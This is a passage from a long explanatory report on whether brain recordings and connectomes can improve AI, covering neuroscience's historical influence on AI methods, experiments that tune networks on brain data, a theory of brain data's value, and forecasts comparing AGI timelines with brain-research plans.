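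None of this clearly settles who owns the recordings. American law doesn't generally treat personal data as the property of the person it describes, so in practice ownership depends on contracts and consent forms. In an article on Precision, Nexithon Technologies wrote, "The atlas is the asset. The implant is just the distribution channel." That is a commentator's view, not Precision's, but a buyer could acquire such an atlas along with the business, and a large AI company could afford any of the implant makers. Participants' say in what the new owner did with their recordings would depend largely on the forms they had signed.

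## Has brain research improved AI? The history and the controlled tests

An AI company would have reason to buy an implant maker's recordings only if they could improve its models. AI took several of its basic ideas from neuroscience, and supporters of brain data usually cite this history. But those ideas predate today's large datasets, so the history isn't evidence of what such datasets are worth. Controlled tests, in which researchers train the same network with and without brain data, are more direct evidence.

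### Four ideas usually credited to neuroscience

The oldest is the artificial neuron. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a switch that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They showed that networks of such switches can carry out logical operations, but their networks didn't learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that brains learn by strengthening the connections between cells that are active together. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, introduced in 1958, was an artificial neuron that learned from its mistakes:

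new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ + *η* × (*t* − *y*) × *x*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the strength of the connection from input *x*ᵢ, *y* is the perceptron's answer (0 or 1), *t* is the right answer, and *η* sets the speed of learning. When the answer is correct, the connection strengths stay the same. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay in The Transmitter, that the lasting contribution was the idea that learning happens in the connections. Every language model still learns by changing the strengths of its connections. The idea came from theory and a few general facts about neurons, and the method that later made it possible to train networks with many layers came from calculus.

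Among AI methods, convolutional networks owe the most to a particular experiment. From 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings of single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Some cells responded to a line at a certain angle in one place, and others to the same angle anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each cell of the second type combines signals from several of the first. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers modelled on the two cell types, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used gradient descent to train a similar network to read handwritten digits. Such networks became the dominant method in computer vision after one won a major competition in 2012, more than fifty years after the first cat recordings. They apply the same filter across the whole image, which departs from biology because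 a brain has no known way to copy connection strengths from one place to another.

With reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, much of the influence went the other way. The method grew partly out of experiments on how animals learn to expect food. In 1988 Richard Sutton published a version that learns from changes in its own predictions, using the error

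*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *V*(*s*) is the reward the system expects from its present situation, *r* is the reward it receives on the next step, *V*(*s*′) is what it expects from the new situation, and *γ* makes distant rewards count for less. A positive *δ* means that things are going better than expected. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. They fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, later fired at a signal that predicted the juice, and went quiet if the juice failed to come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that *δ* would behave in the same way. By then the algorithm was nine years old. Zador's essay counts reinforcement learning as a "home run" for the exchange between the fields, which is fair if animal psychology counts as brain research, but the dopamine recordings didn't produce the algorithm.

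Experience replay has a similar history. With this technique, an AI system stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, so that it doesn't learn only from the latest events. Long-Ji Lin introduced it by 1992. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that when rats slept, neurons in the hippocampus, a region needed for new memories, repeated patterns from the animals' earlier exploration. McNaughton and two colleagues then proposed that this replay teaches the cortex gradually, without overwriting what it already knows. DeepMind cited this research in 2015, when it used experience replay to train a system to play Atari games from the screen. In the game Breakout, the system scored about 317 points with replay and 10 without it. But Lin's technique was older than the rat recordings. Neuroscience may have helped mainly by persuading DeepMind to take the idea seriously,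 since the company's co-founder Demis Hassabis had studied the hippocampus.

In all four cases, the biological evidence came from behaviour, theory or recordings of at most about a hundred neurons. None depended on a wiring map or a large-scale recording.

### What the transformer owes to brains

The transformer's main component is attention, which lets a model use the relevant parts of a text when it processes each word. For every word, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words and takes a weighted average of their values, giving the best matches the most weight. In matrix form,

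attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* contain all the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Earlier language networks read one word at a time and passed signals back to themselves, somewhat as brain circuits do. A transformer compares all the words in a training text at once, which suits graphics processors because they are very good at multiplying matrices.

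Zador has given different accounts of how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, he called transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI". He saw very little in them that he expected to find in a brain, and attributed their success to how well they fit current hardware. But Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, that AI's major leaps all originated in neuroscience. They include attention among these leaps, on the grounds that the cortex must also direct its limited resources to the inputs that matter.

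A brain's need to be selective doesn't imply the queries, keys or softmax used in a transformer's attention mechanism. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced attention for machine translation with two colleagues in 2014, later traced it partly to school translation exercises, in which a pupil's gaze moves back and forth between two texts. That observation about human behaviour didn't require brain recordings. Neuroscience's clearest contribution to the transformer is therefore the older idea of a network of simple units that learns by changing its connections.

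### Two readings of the record

Renato Duarte, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, is more sceptical in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He analysed citations between the two fields and found a growing but narrow connection. AI mostly gives neuroscience tools, while much of what neuroscience gives AI consists of classical concepts. He writes that recent achievements in AI "owe neuroscience surprisingly little in their actual machinery". The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds a reason to expect this to continue. Digital computers can perform a wider range of mathematical operations than neurons, and as long as AI runs on digital computers, it will advance at the pace of their hardware while neuroscience moves slowly.

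Two commentaries summarised on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page argue that this underestimates neuroscience's influence. One points out that people also carry ideas between fields, which a citation graph can miss. Hassabis is an example. Researchers also stop citing an idea once it becomes common knowledge, and few papers on language models still cite McCulloch and Pitts. The other commentary notes that many design choices in current AI resemble supposed properties of the brain. This is weaker evidence, because engineers can reach similar solutions independently, as Lin's work on replay suggests.

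The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) suggests a position between the two, that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, but neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term. The article is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It covers how the fields diverged and where they might meet again.

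Zador is more hopeful. In a 2026 report, he and his coauthors describe three weaknesses that they think scaling alone is unlikely to fix: AI handles the physical world badly, mostly stops learning once training ends, and uses far more energy and data than an animal. They write that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They believe that complete fly connectomes, Neuropixels probes and tools for switching chosen cells on and off now let neuroscientists extract specific algorithms from brains, which wasn't possible before.

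The weaknesses are real, but predictions about what scaling can't do have often been wrong. Zador told Middlebrooks that until the week he tried ChatGPT, he had insisted to people at DeepMind and Google that a language model would never be any good without grounding, a connection between words and the physical world. He now says he was wrong. One mistake doesn't refute his case about robots or continuous learning, but it is a reason to test such claims before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

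It is also unclear from this history whether large datasets would produce more ideas than small experiments did. Supporters can fairly say that nobody had such data in 1959 or 1994. MICrONS has since collected it, but its wiring map hasn't yet led to a publicly known algorithm.

### Image networks trained on animal recordings

A different approach doesn't require anyone to understand the brain's algorithm. Researchers train a network on its ordinary task and on brain recordings together, by minimising

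total error = *a* × task error + *b* × brain error

The task error might count how often the network misidentifies a picture. The brain error measures how badly the network's internal activity predicts an animal's brain response to the same picture, or how much the network and the brain differ in which pictures produce similar activity. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much weight each error gets. After training, the network works without any brain data.

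It is hard to show that an improvement comes from the information in brain recordings. Almost any additional constraint can stop a network from memorising its training examples, an effect called regularisation. A fair test therefore needs a control network trained on scrambled recordings or on artificial data with similar statistics.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2019, the Baylor team trained a network using mouse brain recordings. It matched an ordinary network on clean images and did substantially better on noisy ones than both the ordinary network and controls with other training targets. It was also more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make a network misidentify it.

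In 2020, Callie Federer and colleagues ran a similar test with recordings from monkey visual cortex. Training on the recordings improved object recognition modestly but consistently, across small and large networks, but so did training on random data with the same statistical properties. At least part of the gain therefore did not depend on how monkeys see particular objects.

Later experiments with monkeys were more encouraging. In 2021 Shahd Safarani and colleagues trained a network to classify images and predict activity in the primary visual cortex. The network became more robust to distortions it had never seen in training, and often did nearly as well as one partly trained on distorted images. But training on distorted images is an easier way to get the same result, since anyone can distort images on a computer. Joel Dapello and colleagues then used recordings from a higher visual area,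 which responds to whole objects. Their networks became harder to fool and made more human-like choices, but the benefits didn't extend to types of object missing from the brain data.

Some of the Baylor researchers later found a simple explanation for part of their result. Robust networks, including the brain-trained ones, relied more on the coarse features of an image and less on fine detail. In 2023 the researchers reported that blurring images before feeding them to a network also protects it against attacks and distortions, so engineers can get this benefit without mouse brain data.

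The largest recent study is *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026). It compared more than 600 vision networks using eight datasets of brain responses to images, recorded from monkeys with electrodes and from people with fMRI, EEG or MEG. More ordinary training made the networks' activity match the brain's more closely, but the improvement levelled off. Training on brain data as well improved the match further, with no clear sign of a limit in the amounts tested. The gains carried over to other datasets and other kinds of recording, which suggests that the networks learned something general about visual responses. Training on one noisy EEG dataset, however, made the match slightly worse.

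This confirms at larger scale that brain data can make a network more brain-like, but not that it makes the network better at anything else. The brain-tuned networks became less accurate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Gokce and colleagues also found that CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual cortex, matched brains much better than transformers did after a little training, but that transformers could overtake it after a lot. A brain-like design seems to give an early advantage that shrinks as training data increases. If the same holds for useful skills, brain data will help least in the largest models, which AI companies care about most.

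### Speech and language models tuned on brain scans

For language, researchers usually start with a trained model and tune it to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening. Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe did this in 2019 with BERT, an early transformer, using fMRI and MEG. BERT became better at predicting brain activity. Its performance on language tasks stayed about the same, which was reassuring but gave AI companies no reason to use the method.

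Speech models have produced better results. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Toneva tuned three families of speech model on fMRI from people listening to stories. These models learn from sound and tend to represent how words sound better than what they mean. After tuning, they relied less on sound when predicting activity in the brain's language areas, and they improved consistently on a range of other tasks. The team also tuned models on scrambled fMRI for comparison, so regularisation alone is a less likely explanation here than in Federer's experiment.

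A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), tuned models on several people's scans at once. The tuned models needed only about a fifth as much data from a person to match the original models' best predictions of brain activity, and eventually improved on those predictions by up to 50 per cent. Both figures measure how well a model predicts brain activity, not how well it understands speech. The study also tested phonetic tasks, and acknowledged that a model tuned on more brain data can lose some of its earlier skills as it specialises.

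*Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) lists several other positive results. Tuning on brain data has improved speech recognition, several audio tasks, and language tasks in more than one language. Zhang and colleagues have used recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface to train speech models, and Xiao and colleagues report that fMRI-guided tuning improved a language model's deductive reasoning. The reasoning result is the most interesting for general AI because companies spend heavily to improve reasoning. It needs independent replication with larger models and a comparison with ordinary training on reasoning problems.

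The table compares the tests that best show what kind of evidence exists. Parameter counts are approximate and refer to the standard versions of the networks.

| Test | Brain data | Network size | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baylor, 2019 | Thousands of mouse neurons | 11 million | No brain data; other training targets | Much better on noisy images |
| Federer, 2020 | Monkey visual cortex | Up to 138 million | Random data with the same statistics | Modest gain; random data also helped |
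| Schwartz, 2019 | fMRI and MEG during reading | 110 million | Original BERT | Language skills about the same |
| Moussa, 2024 | fMRI during stories | About 95 million | Original models; scrambled fMRI | Consistent gains on speech tasks |
| Gokce, 2026 | Electrodes, fMRI, EEG and MEG | 22 million | No brain data; shuffled pairs of image and response | More brain-like; less accurate on ImageNet |

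These networks are tiny by current standards. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, about 3,700 times as many as BERT. Small speech models also lack knowledge that large text models already have. A listener's brain activity depends on the meaning of the words, so training on fMRI data can improve a speech model's grasp of meaning, but training on text could probably do the same for much less money. The 2025 follow-up included a useful comparison, a speech model tuned on a language model's internal activity instead of a brain's. Any future study claiming that brain data contain something special should include the same comparison.

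### How many examples a brain recording is worth

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, offer a theory that accounts for many of these results. They describe earlier gains as modest and hard to interpret, and measure the value of brain data by an exchange rate, *ρ*:

error(*B*, *T*) = error(0, *T* + *ρB*)

A model trained on *B* brain samples and *T* ordinary examples has the same error as one trained on *T* + *ρB* ordinary examples alone. If *ρ* is 2, scanning someone's brain while they look at a picture improves the model as much as adding two labelled pictures.

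The theory uses a simple linear model. An input has *d* features, the recorded brain area responds to *k* of them, and the task depends mostly on those *k*. Recordings then help by showing which features to ignore. For example, a network that learns to recognise a face from labels alone has to learn that single flickering pixels don't matter. If the brain doesn't respond to those pixels, recordings from it suggest that the network can ignore them.

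The exchange rate falls as brain data accumulate, because new recordings increasingly repeat the same hint. With unlimited recordings and a large number of ordinary examples, their total value approaches

*v* = *σ*² (*d* − *k*)² / (*d m*²)

labelled examples, where *σ*² is the noise in the labels and *m* measures how much the task depends on features that the recorded area doesn't respond to. Brain data are therefore most valuable when labels are noisy and the brain area is well suited to the task. Doubling *m* cuts the maximum value to a quarter.

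The share of ordinary examples that brain data can replace is *v* / (*T* + *v*), where *v* is the number of examples the recordings are equivalent to and *T* is the number the project still uses. If a complete set of recordings is equivalent to a million examples, it would halve the number needed in a project that still uses a million, but save only 0.1 per cent in one that still uses a billion. This is a strong reason to doubt that brain recordings will matter much for skills that companies can already teach with huge amounts of data. It also suggests looking for gains where good examples are scarce.

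Lewis and colleagues also find that recordings unrelated to the task can give a small benefit through regularisation, as Federer's random data did. Brain data can even make a model perform worse with some adversarial inputs.

Cost further limits when brain data is worth collecting. In one example, the researchers found that collecting it stopped being worthwhile once a brain sample cost 20 times as much as a label. If a scanner costs $500 an hour, a labeller earns $15 an hour, and each gets through one picture every two seconds, a brain sample costs about 33 times as much as a label. The researchers had also deliberately made the example favourable to brain data in other respects. Even when collecting is worthwhile, the best dataset under the theory is small, because most of the benefit comes from the first samples.

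Real brains and networks aren't linear, so the numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. The theory also assumes that researchers can write down the right answer for each example. Brain data might help more with skills that people can't easily put into words or demonstrate, and the most ambitious proposal for using brain data is based on that possibility.

### The proposal to train general AI on brain data

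*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, January 2026) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, partly on recordings of the human brain. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. Maël Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

Donoso starts from the fact that everything people write or say originates in their brains. He calls a person's brain activity *B*, their observable actions *A*, and the part of brain activity that instruments can measure *B*\*. Current models train on text and speech, which belong to *A*, so they learn only from the outputs of human thought. Donoso hypothesizes that *B*\* contains information about thinking that is missing from *A*, and that adding it could correct weaknesses in perception, values, planning and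 concept formation.

Brain data are scarce, so the paper proposes using them only for a few valuable steps in training. One method, reinforcement learning from human brain, would extend the usual practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers by using brain signals to help show what a person values about an answer. The other, chain of thought from human brain, would use recordings of people reasoning to guide a model's own step-by-step reasoning. The first method has a precedent in 2010 work by Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues, who used EEG to teach a robot by treating the brain's reaction to the robot's movements as a reward signal.

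The claim that brain signals contain more than behaviour does is true in a basic sense, as the decoding of silent counting from implants showed. But information can be absent from behaviour and still be useless for AI. A scan also reflects breathing, boredom and an itchy nose. The extra information has to help predict the right answer, *Y*, once the question *X* and the person's actions are already known. In the language of information theory, the requirement is

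*I*(*Y*; *B*\* | *X*, *A*) > 0

and nobody has shown that this quantity is large for difficult reasoning or moral judgement. Behaviour is also a stronger competitor than the proposal implies. *A* includes ratings, but researchers could also collect written explanations, confidence estimates, hesitation and eye movements, all of which cost less than a brain scan. An EEG signal that someone has noticed a mistake adds little if the same person would gladly press a button.

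Donoso's argument about planning and reasoning has also weakened. Donoso attributes current limitations partly to the superficial nature of text and other human-generated data. But language models now solve open problems in mathematics, as Zador and colleagues acknowledge, and they reached that level without brain recordings. The argument is stronger for values and perception, where a person's explanation may leave out much of what led to a judgement. Donoso also suggests that future advances in neuroscience could reveal new signals in old recordings. That is plausible, but such advances can't recover details that a low-resolution scanner never measured.

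An experiment could test the hypothesis fairly cheaply. Twenty people would each spend ten hours in a scanner, comparing pairs of AI answers to hard questions that have known solutions. Researchers would record brain activity, choices, confidence, hesitation and eye movements, then train copies of the same language model on

- the choices alone
- the choices and all the other behaviour
- the choices, the behaviour and the brain recordings
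- the same material, with each person's recordings shuffled between questions
- the choices and as many extra choices as the cost of scanning would buy

The third version would have to beat all the others on new questions, judged by different people. Beating the second would show that brain signals contain useful information missing from behaviour. Beating the shuffled version would rule out regularisation as the explanation, and beating the last would show that scanning was worth the money. At $500 an hour, the 200 hours of scanning would cost $100,000. If people make one comparison a minute, that buys 12,000 comparisons with brain data, or 400,000 without it from labellers paid $15 an hour. To justify the expense, brain data would have to make each comparison about 33 times as valuable. Repeating the test with models of several sizes would show whether any advantage persists as models improve.

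No such result exists for a large general-purpose model, and there is no public evidence that any leading AI model of 2026 was trained on brain recordings. Donoso writes that large language and multimodal models are never trained on neuroimaging data. Companies keep much of their training data secret, so an unannounced experiment is possible. But the published gains are small and have mostly come from models thousands of times smaller than the ones these companies sell.

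## Would more data reveal how the brain learns, and in time to matter for AI?

Training AI directly on brain recordings has produced only small gains so far. Astera and Markowitz hope for larger gains from finding the brain's principles in the data and using them to build better AI. Nobody has yet done this with a large brain dataset, so the case for it depends mostly on theory.

### The case for more data

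The case has four premises:

- Brains learn from fewer examples than AI systems do, and on much less power.
- Some procedure in the brain makes this possible.
- Enough data on the brain's structure and activity would let researchers work the procedure out.
- The procedure would also work on computer chips.

AI systems use far more energy and data to learn than people do. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, roughly a 14,000th as much. This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because a company can train a model once and then run millions of copies, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) mentions a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten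 million labelled examples. A child who heard one labelled example every second, day and night, would need almost four months to hear that many.

Astera calls the brain "living proof" that a more efficient path to intelligence exists, but some of its efficiency may come from its hardware. Computers keep memory and processing in separate places, and Zador and colleagues write that moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic does. Synapses both store and process information, so there is much less to move. An ordinary chip running a learning rule copied from the brain would still use energy to move data between memory and processor.

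Investors are funding the idea anyway. In June 2026, the start-up Flourish raised $500 million to build brain-inspired AI that would use less than a tenth of the power of current systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The premise about data is the most doubtful. Astera Institute argues that limited technology held neuroscience back for decades and that this barrier "has largely fallen". In The Transmitter, Markowitz asks for whole-brain recordings, and for maps of the molecules where neurons meet glia, the brain's support cells, to show how connections change. Zador and colleagues are more cautious about wiring maps, writing that "anatomy is necessary but not sufficient". They think a map can narrow down how a circuit works if researchers combine it with measurements of living cells and with models.

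Their report came out of a workshop the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025. It matches each weakness of current AI with principles from neuroscience.

| Weakness of AI | How brains manage |
|---|---|
| Acting in the physical world | Brain and body evolved together; the brain predicts the results of its own actions |
| Learning after training, and coping with surprises | Memory systems work at different speeds; neuromodulators control when and how much to learn; fast, simple circuits handle emergencies |
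| Energy and data | Few neurons fire at any moment; the same parts store and process information |

Most of these principles are decades old and came from small experiments. One example is how the brain adjusts the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. New glasses make the reflex slightly wrong, and the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days before passing the correction to a faster circuit in the brainstem. Neuroscientists had worked out the main features of this process by the 1990s. The theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly dates from 1995.

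If engineers haven't made full use of these ideas, a shortage of data is probably not the main reason. Zador and colleagues partly agree. They write that biological insights go unused for years because nobody who could implement them understands their significance, and they want more researchers trained in both fields. Such training would address this problem more directly than collecting another petabyte of images.

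Larger datasets can still add important details. In the 1990s, for example, dopamine seemed to broadcast a single number, the error in the animal's prediction of reward. More recent recordings show that dopamine signals differ between cells and regions, which an engineer copying the older account would have missed.

### Learned parameters and the rule that produced them

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI and its risks, doubts that wiring maps will reveal how the cortex learns. A map of the cortex, he argues, mostly records learned parameters, and provides only indirect evidence about the rule that produced them. For a single connection, the problem looks like this:

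*w*(now) = *w*(start) + Σ *f*(activity at time *t*)

Here *w* is the connection's strength, the sum runs over the animal's whole life, and *f* is the learning rule. A connectome gives a rough estimate of *w*(now), but not the starting strength or the activity, so many different rules could fit the same map.

Even perfect knowledge of all the parameters might not show how the brain learns. Suppose a program has to find the straight line that best fits some points. It could adjust the line a little at a time until the error stops falling, or it could calculate the answer in one step from a formula. Both methods end with the same line, so nobody could tell from the line which one the program used.

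However, learned parameters sometimes contain clues about the learning rule. Suppose two connections always carry the same signal and their strengths have to add up to 1. Gradient descent starting from zero would set both to 0.5, whereas a rule that favours few connections would set one to 1 and the other to 0. A researcher could tell the two rules apart from the final strengths, but would have to know the starting strengths, because gradient descent starting from 0.6 and 0 would end at 0.8 and 0.2.

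Brain tissue does contain clues of this kind. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues examined a tiny block of rat hippocampus with an electron microscope and found pairs of synapses that connected the same axon to the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair had probably experienced much the same activity, and they were nearly the same size. This suggests that the rule setting a synapse's size is quite precise, although it doesn't show what the rule is.

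Another possible answer to Byrnes is to map brains before and after learning. Electron microscopy destroys the brain, so researchers can't map the same animal twice. They would have to compare trained animals with untrained ones, but the worm maps showed that individuals differ a great deal even without training. Separating the effects of training from this variation would take many maps, so researchers will probably have to compare small blocks of tissue instead of whole mouse brains.

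Molecular marks could show which synapses have changed recently. In another experiment from 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues gave mice a light-sensitive protein that gathered at recently strengthened synapses in the motor cortex. When the researchers shone blue light on the cortex, those synapses shrank and the mice got worse at a task they had just learned. The marks had therefore identified synapses that mattered for the new skill, but they couldn't show which pattern of activity had strengthened those synapses.

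To find that out, researchers need to watch activity and synapses together while an animal learns. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama did this in a 2025 study, following individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice over several days of training. On some branches of a neuron, synapses grew stronger if they were active at the same time as their neighbours. On other branches, strengthening depended on whether the synapses were active when the neuron itself fired. This is the strongest reply to Byrnes, because it shows that researchers can observe learning rules in a living cortex. But it also suggests that a single neuron uses more than one rule, which makes a simple core algorithm less likely.

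Byrnes is therefore probably right about wiring maps on their own, but his objection is much weaker against data collected during learning. But the best-funded new programmes aren't mainly designed to collect that kind of data. Stanford's scanners can't detect individual synapses, and Astera's published plans focus on recording and stimulating neurons to find out how the brain represents things.

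Byrnes doesn't think brain-like AI is far off, though. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that a circuit can do something simple even if its workings are hopelessly complicated. His example is a group of about thirty neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach. Scientists have long known its wiring and still can't fully explain how it works, but a programmer could produce the same kind of rhythm with one line of code. If the cortex is similar, engineers could copy what it does without understanding every cell, and might not need huge brain datasets.

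Nobody has described the cortex's function as exactly as the stomach circuit's, and without such a description an engineer doesn't know what code to write. Byrnes believes that researchers already vaguely understand the cortex's algorithms, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

### What a small genome implies

Another argument for a compact procedure starts from DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits to record:

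3 × 10⁹ × 2 / 8 = 750 million bytes, or 750 megabytes

The brain has around 100 trillion synapses. To list its wiring, one would have to name the receiving neuron for each synapse, and picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits:

10¹⁴ × 36 / 8 = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 450 terabytes

The list would be about 600,000 times the size of the genome, even without synapse strengths. The ratio is very different for smaller animals.

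| Animal | Genome | List of its wiring | Wiring compared with genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 25 megabytes | 5 kilobytes | 5,000 times smaller |
| Fruit fly | About 35 megabytes | About 110 megabytes | 3 times larger |
| Human | 750 megabytes | 450 terabytes | 600,000 times larger |

A worm's genome has room for the worm's complete wiring diagram many times over. A human genome is too small to hold the wiring diagram of a human brain, so it must contain rules for growing one, and experience and chance must determine the rest of the wiring. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". It is a good reason to expect repeated circuits in the human brain, and to be wary of using the worm as a guide to larger brains.

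The argument doesn't show that the rules are short, since 750 megabytes can hold a lot of instructions. Even if only a tenth of the genome matters, roughly the share that evolution seems to preserve, that leaves 75 megabytes, as much text as a hundred novels. Many of those instructions are for building livers and bones, but the part for the brain could still be far too long and intricate to call an algorithm.

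A compact description also wouldn't necessarily be better than what AI already has. AI already uses a short procedure to produce a very large network. A programmer can write a basic program for training a transformer in a few hundred lines. The largest Llama 3 model's parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour isn't learned, which is awkward for people looking for a master learning algorithm. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Even when animals do learn, they often start with brain circuitry suited to the task. A young rat's hippocampus begins to form a map of space the first time the rat explores outside the nest, so the rat has to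 learn the places but not how to map them.

If Zador is right, animals need few examples partly because they inherit much of their ability through evolution. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* models this as two loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life, and in the outer loop, evolution changes the genome that sets up the animal's brain. Because the genome is small, the outer loop has to find simple circuits that can be reused. On this account, comparing a child with a language model is misleading because it leaves out hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which count as part of the child's training. But the argument is weakest for humans, who spend a long time learning and pick up skills, such as reading, that evolution can't have prepared them for directly.

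The genome argument also affects which data are worth collecting. Whatever evolution supplies should be present at birth and shared by most members of a species. Wiring maps of several newborn animals might therefore reveal more about what evolution supplies than one very detailed map of an adult. Engineers could then try starting their networks with similar wiring. But *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that nobody has yet imitated evolution well enough to discover powerful designs systematically.

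The human genome also shows that complete data doesn't guarantee understanding. Scientists had sequenced nearly all of it by 2003 and filled the last large gaps in 2022. The sequence fits on a memory stick and contains the inherited instructions for building a brain, but scientists still can't work out from it how the brain learns.

### The microprocessor test

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether complete data are enough to understand a system, using a machine that engineers already understand. The machine was the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I; a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and worked out how all of its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.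 Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

The researchers thus had everything that supporters of brain data want, including a perfect wiring map, a record of all the activity and the freedom to do any experiment. They applied standard neuroscience methods and checked the results against what engineers know about the chip. A good analysis should have found that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, using parts such as adders and registers.

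The methods found patterns but did not provide that explanation. An algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes sorted the transistors in one part of the chip into several types, although they are all physically the same type. Some of the groups did correspond to different roles in the circuit. When the researchers disabled transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Each of these does a small job that some games happen to need, but a careless scientist might have concluded that one was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neurons in visual cortex respond to edges, but the researchers could learn little from this about what the transistors were for.

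One reply is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. The games are programs stored in memory, so the chip's wiring is the same for all of them. A brain stores much of what it has learned in its connections, and damage to a particular area often affects a particular ability. Jonas and Kording accept this, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, whereas brains have hundreds of types of neuron and a lot of randomness.

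Critics can also say that the experiments were badly chosen, because playing a video game uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording concede that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. They didn't do this because neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain.

The best reply is that the data were sufficient and the methods were at fault. Engineers who know digital electronics can look for standard parts in a wiring diagram and work out what a chip does. Brown (2014) recalls an older version of this point, about a broken radio, in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer traces the circuit and understands it, while a biologist removes one part from each of a hundred radios and listens for changes. The engineer succeeds by having a theory about what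 the parts do. The team that explained learning in the elephantnose fish likewise knew what the circuit was for before it got the map.

This reply answers the charge that brain data is useless, but it doesn't support the claim that more data will produce the missing theory. Weiler, in *New Stanford center bridges neuroscience and data science to decode the brain*, writes that in neuroscience "data collection is outpacing insight".

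Language models may be a better comparison than a chip, because they learn and store what they learn in their connections. Their developers can read every parameter, record all the activity and repeat any experiment, yet McCaleb complains that nobody can reliably explain why these models make the decisions they do. If complete data haven't been enough to explain an artificial network, there is little reason to expect partial data to explain a brain. Developers do know how language models learn, but only because they wrote the learning algorithm.

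### Forecasts and finishing dates

Even if the data eventually revealed something useful, they might come too late to affect how companies build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a lower standard, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

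The table sets these forecasts beside the plans for brain research. Zador and colleagues' dates count from the October 2026 draft of their report.

| Event | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Stanford finishes its brain scans | About 2031 |
| Rough digital twin of a whole mouse brain (Zador and colleagues) | By about 2031 |
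| Astera's neuroscience commitment ends | About the end of 2035 |
| Twin based on a primate connectome (Zador and colleagues) | About 2036 |
| Working twin of a human brain (Zador and colleagues) | About 2046 |

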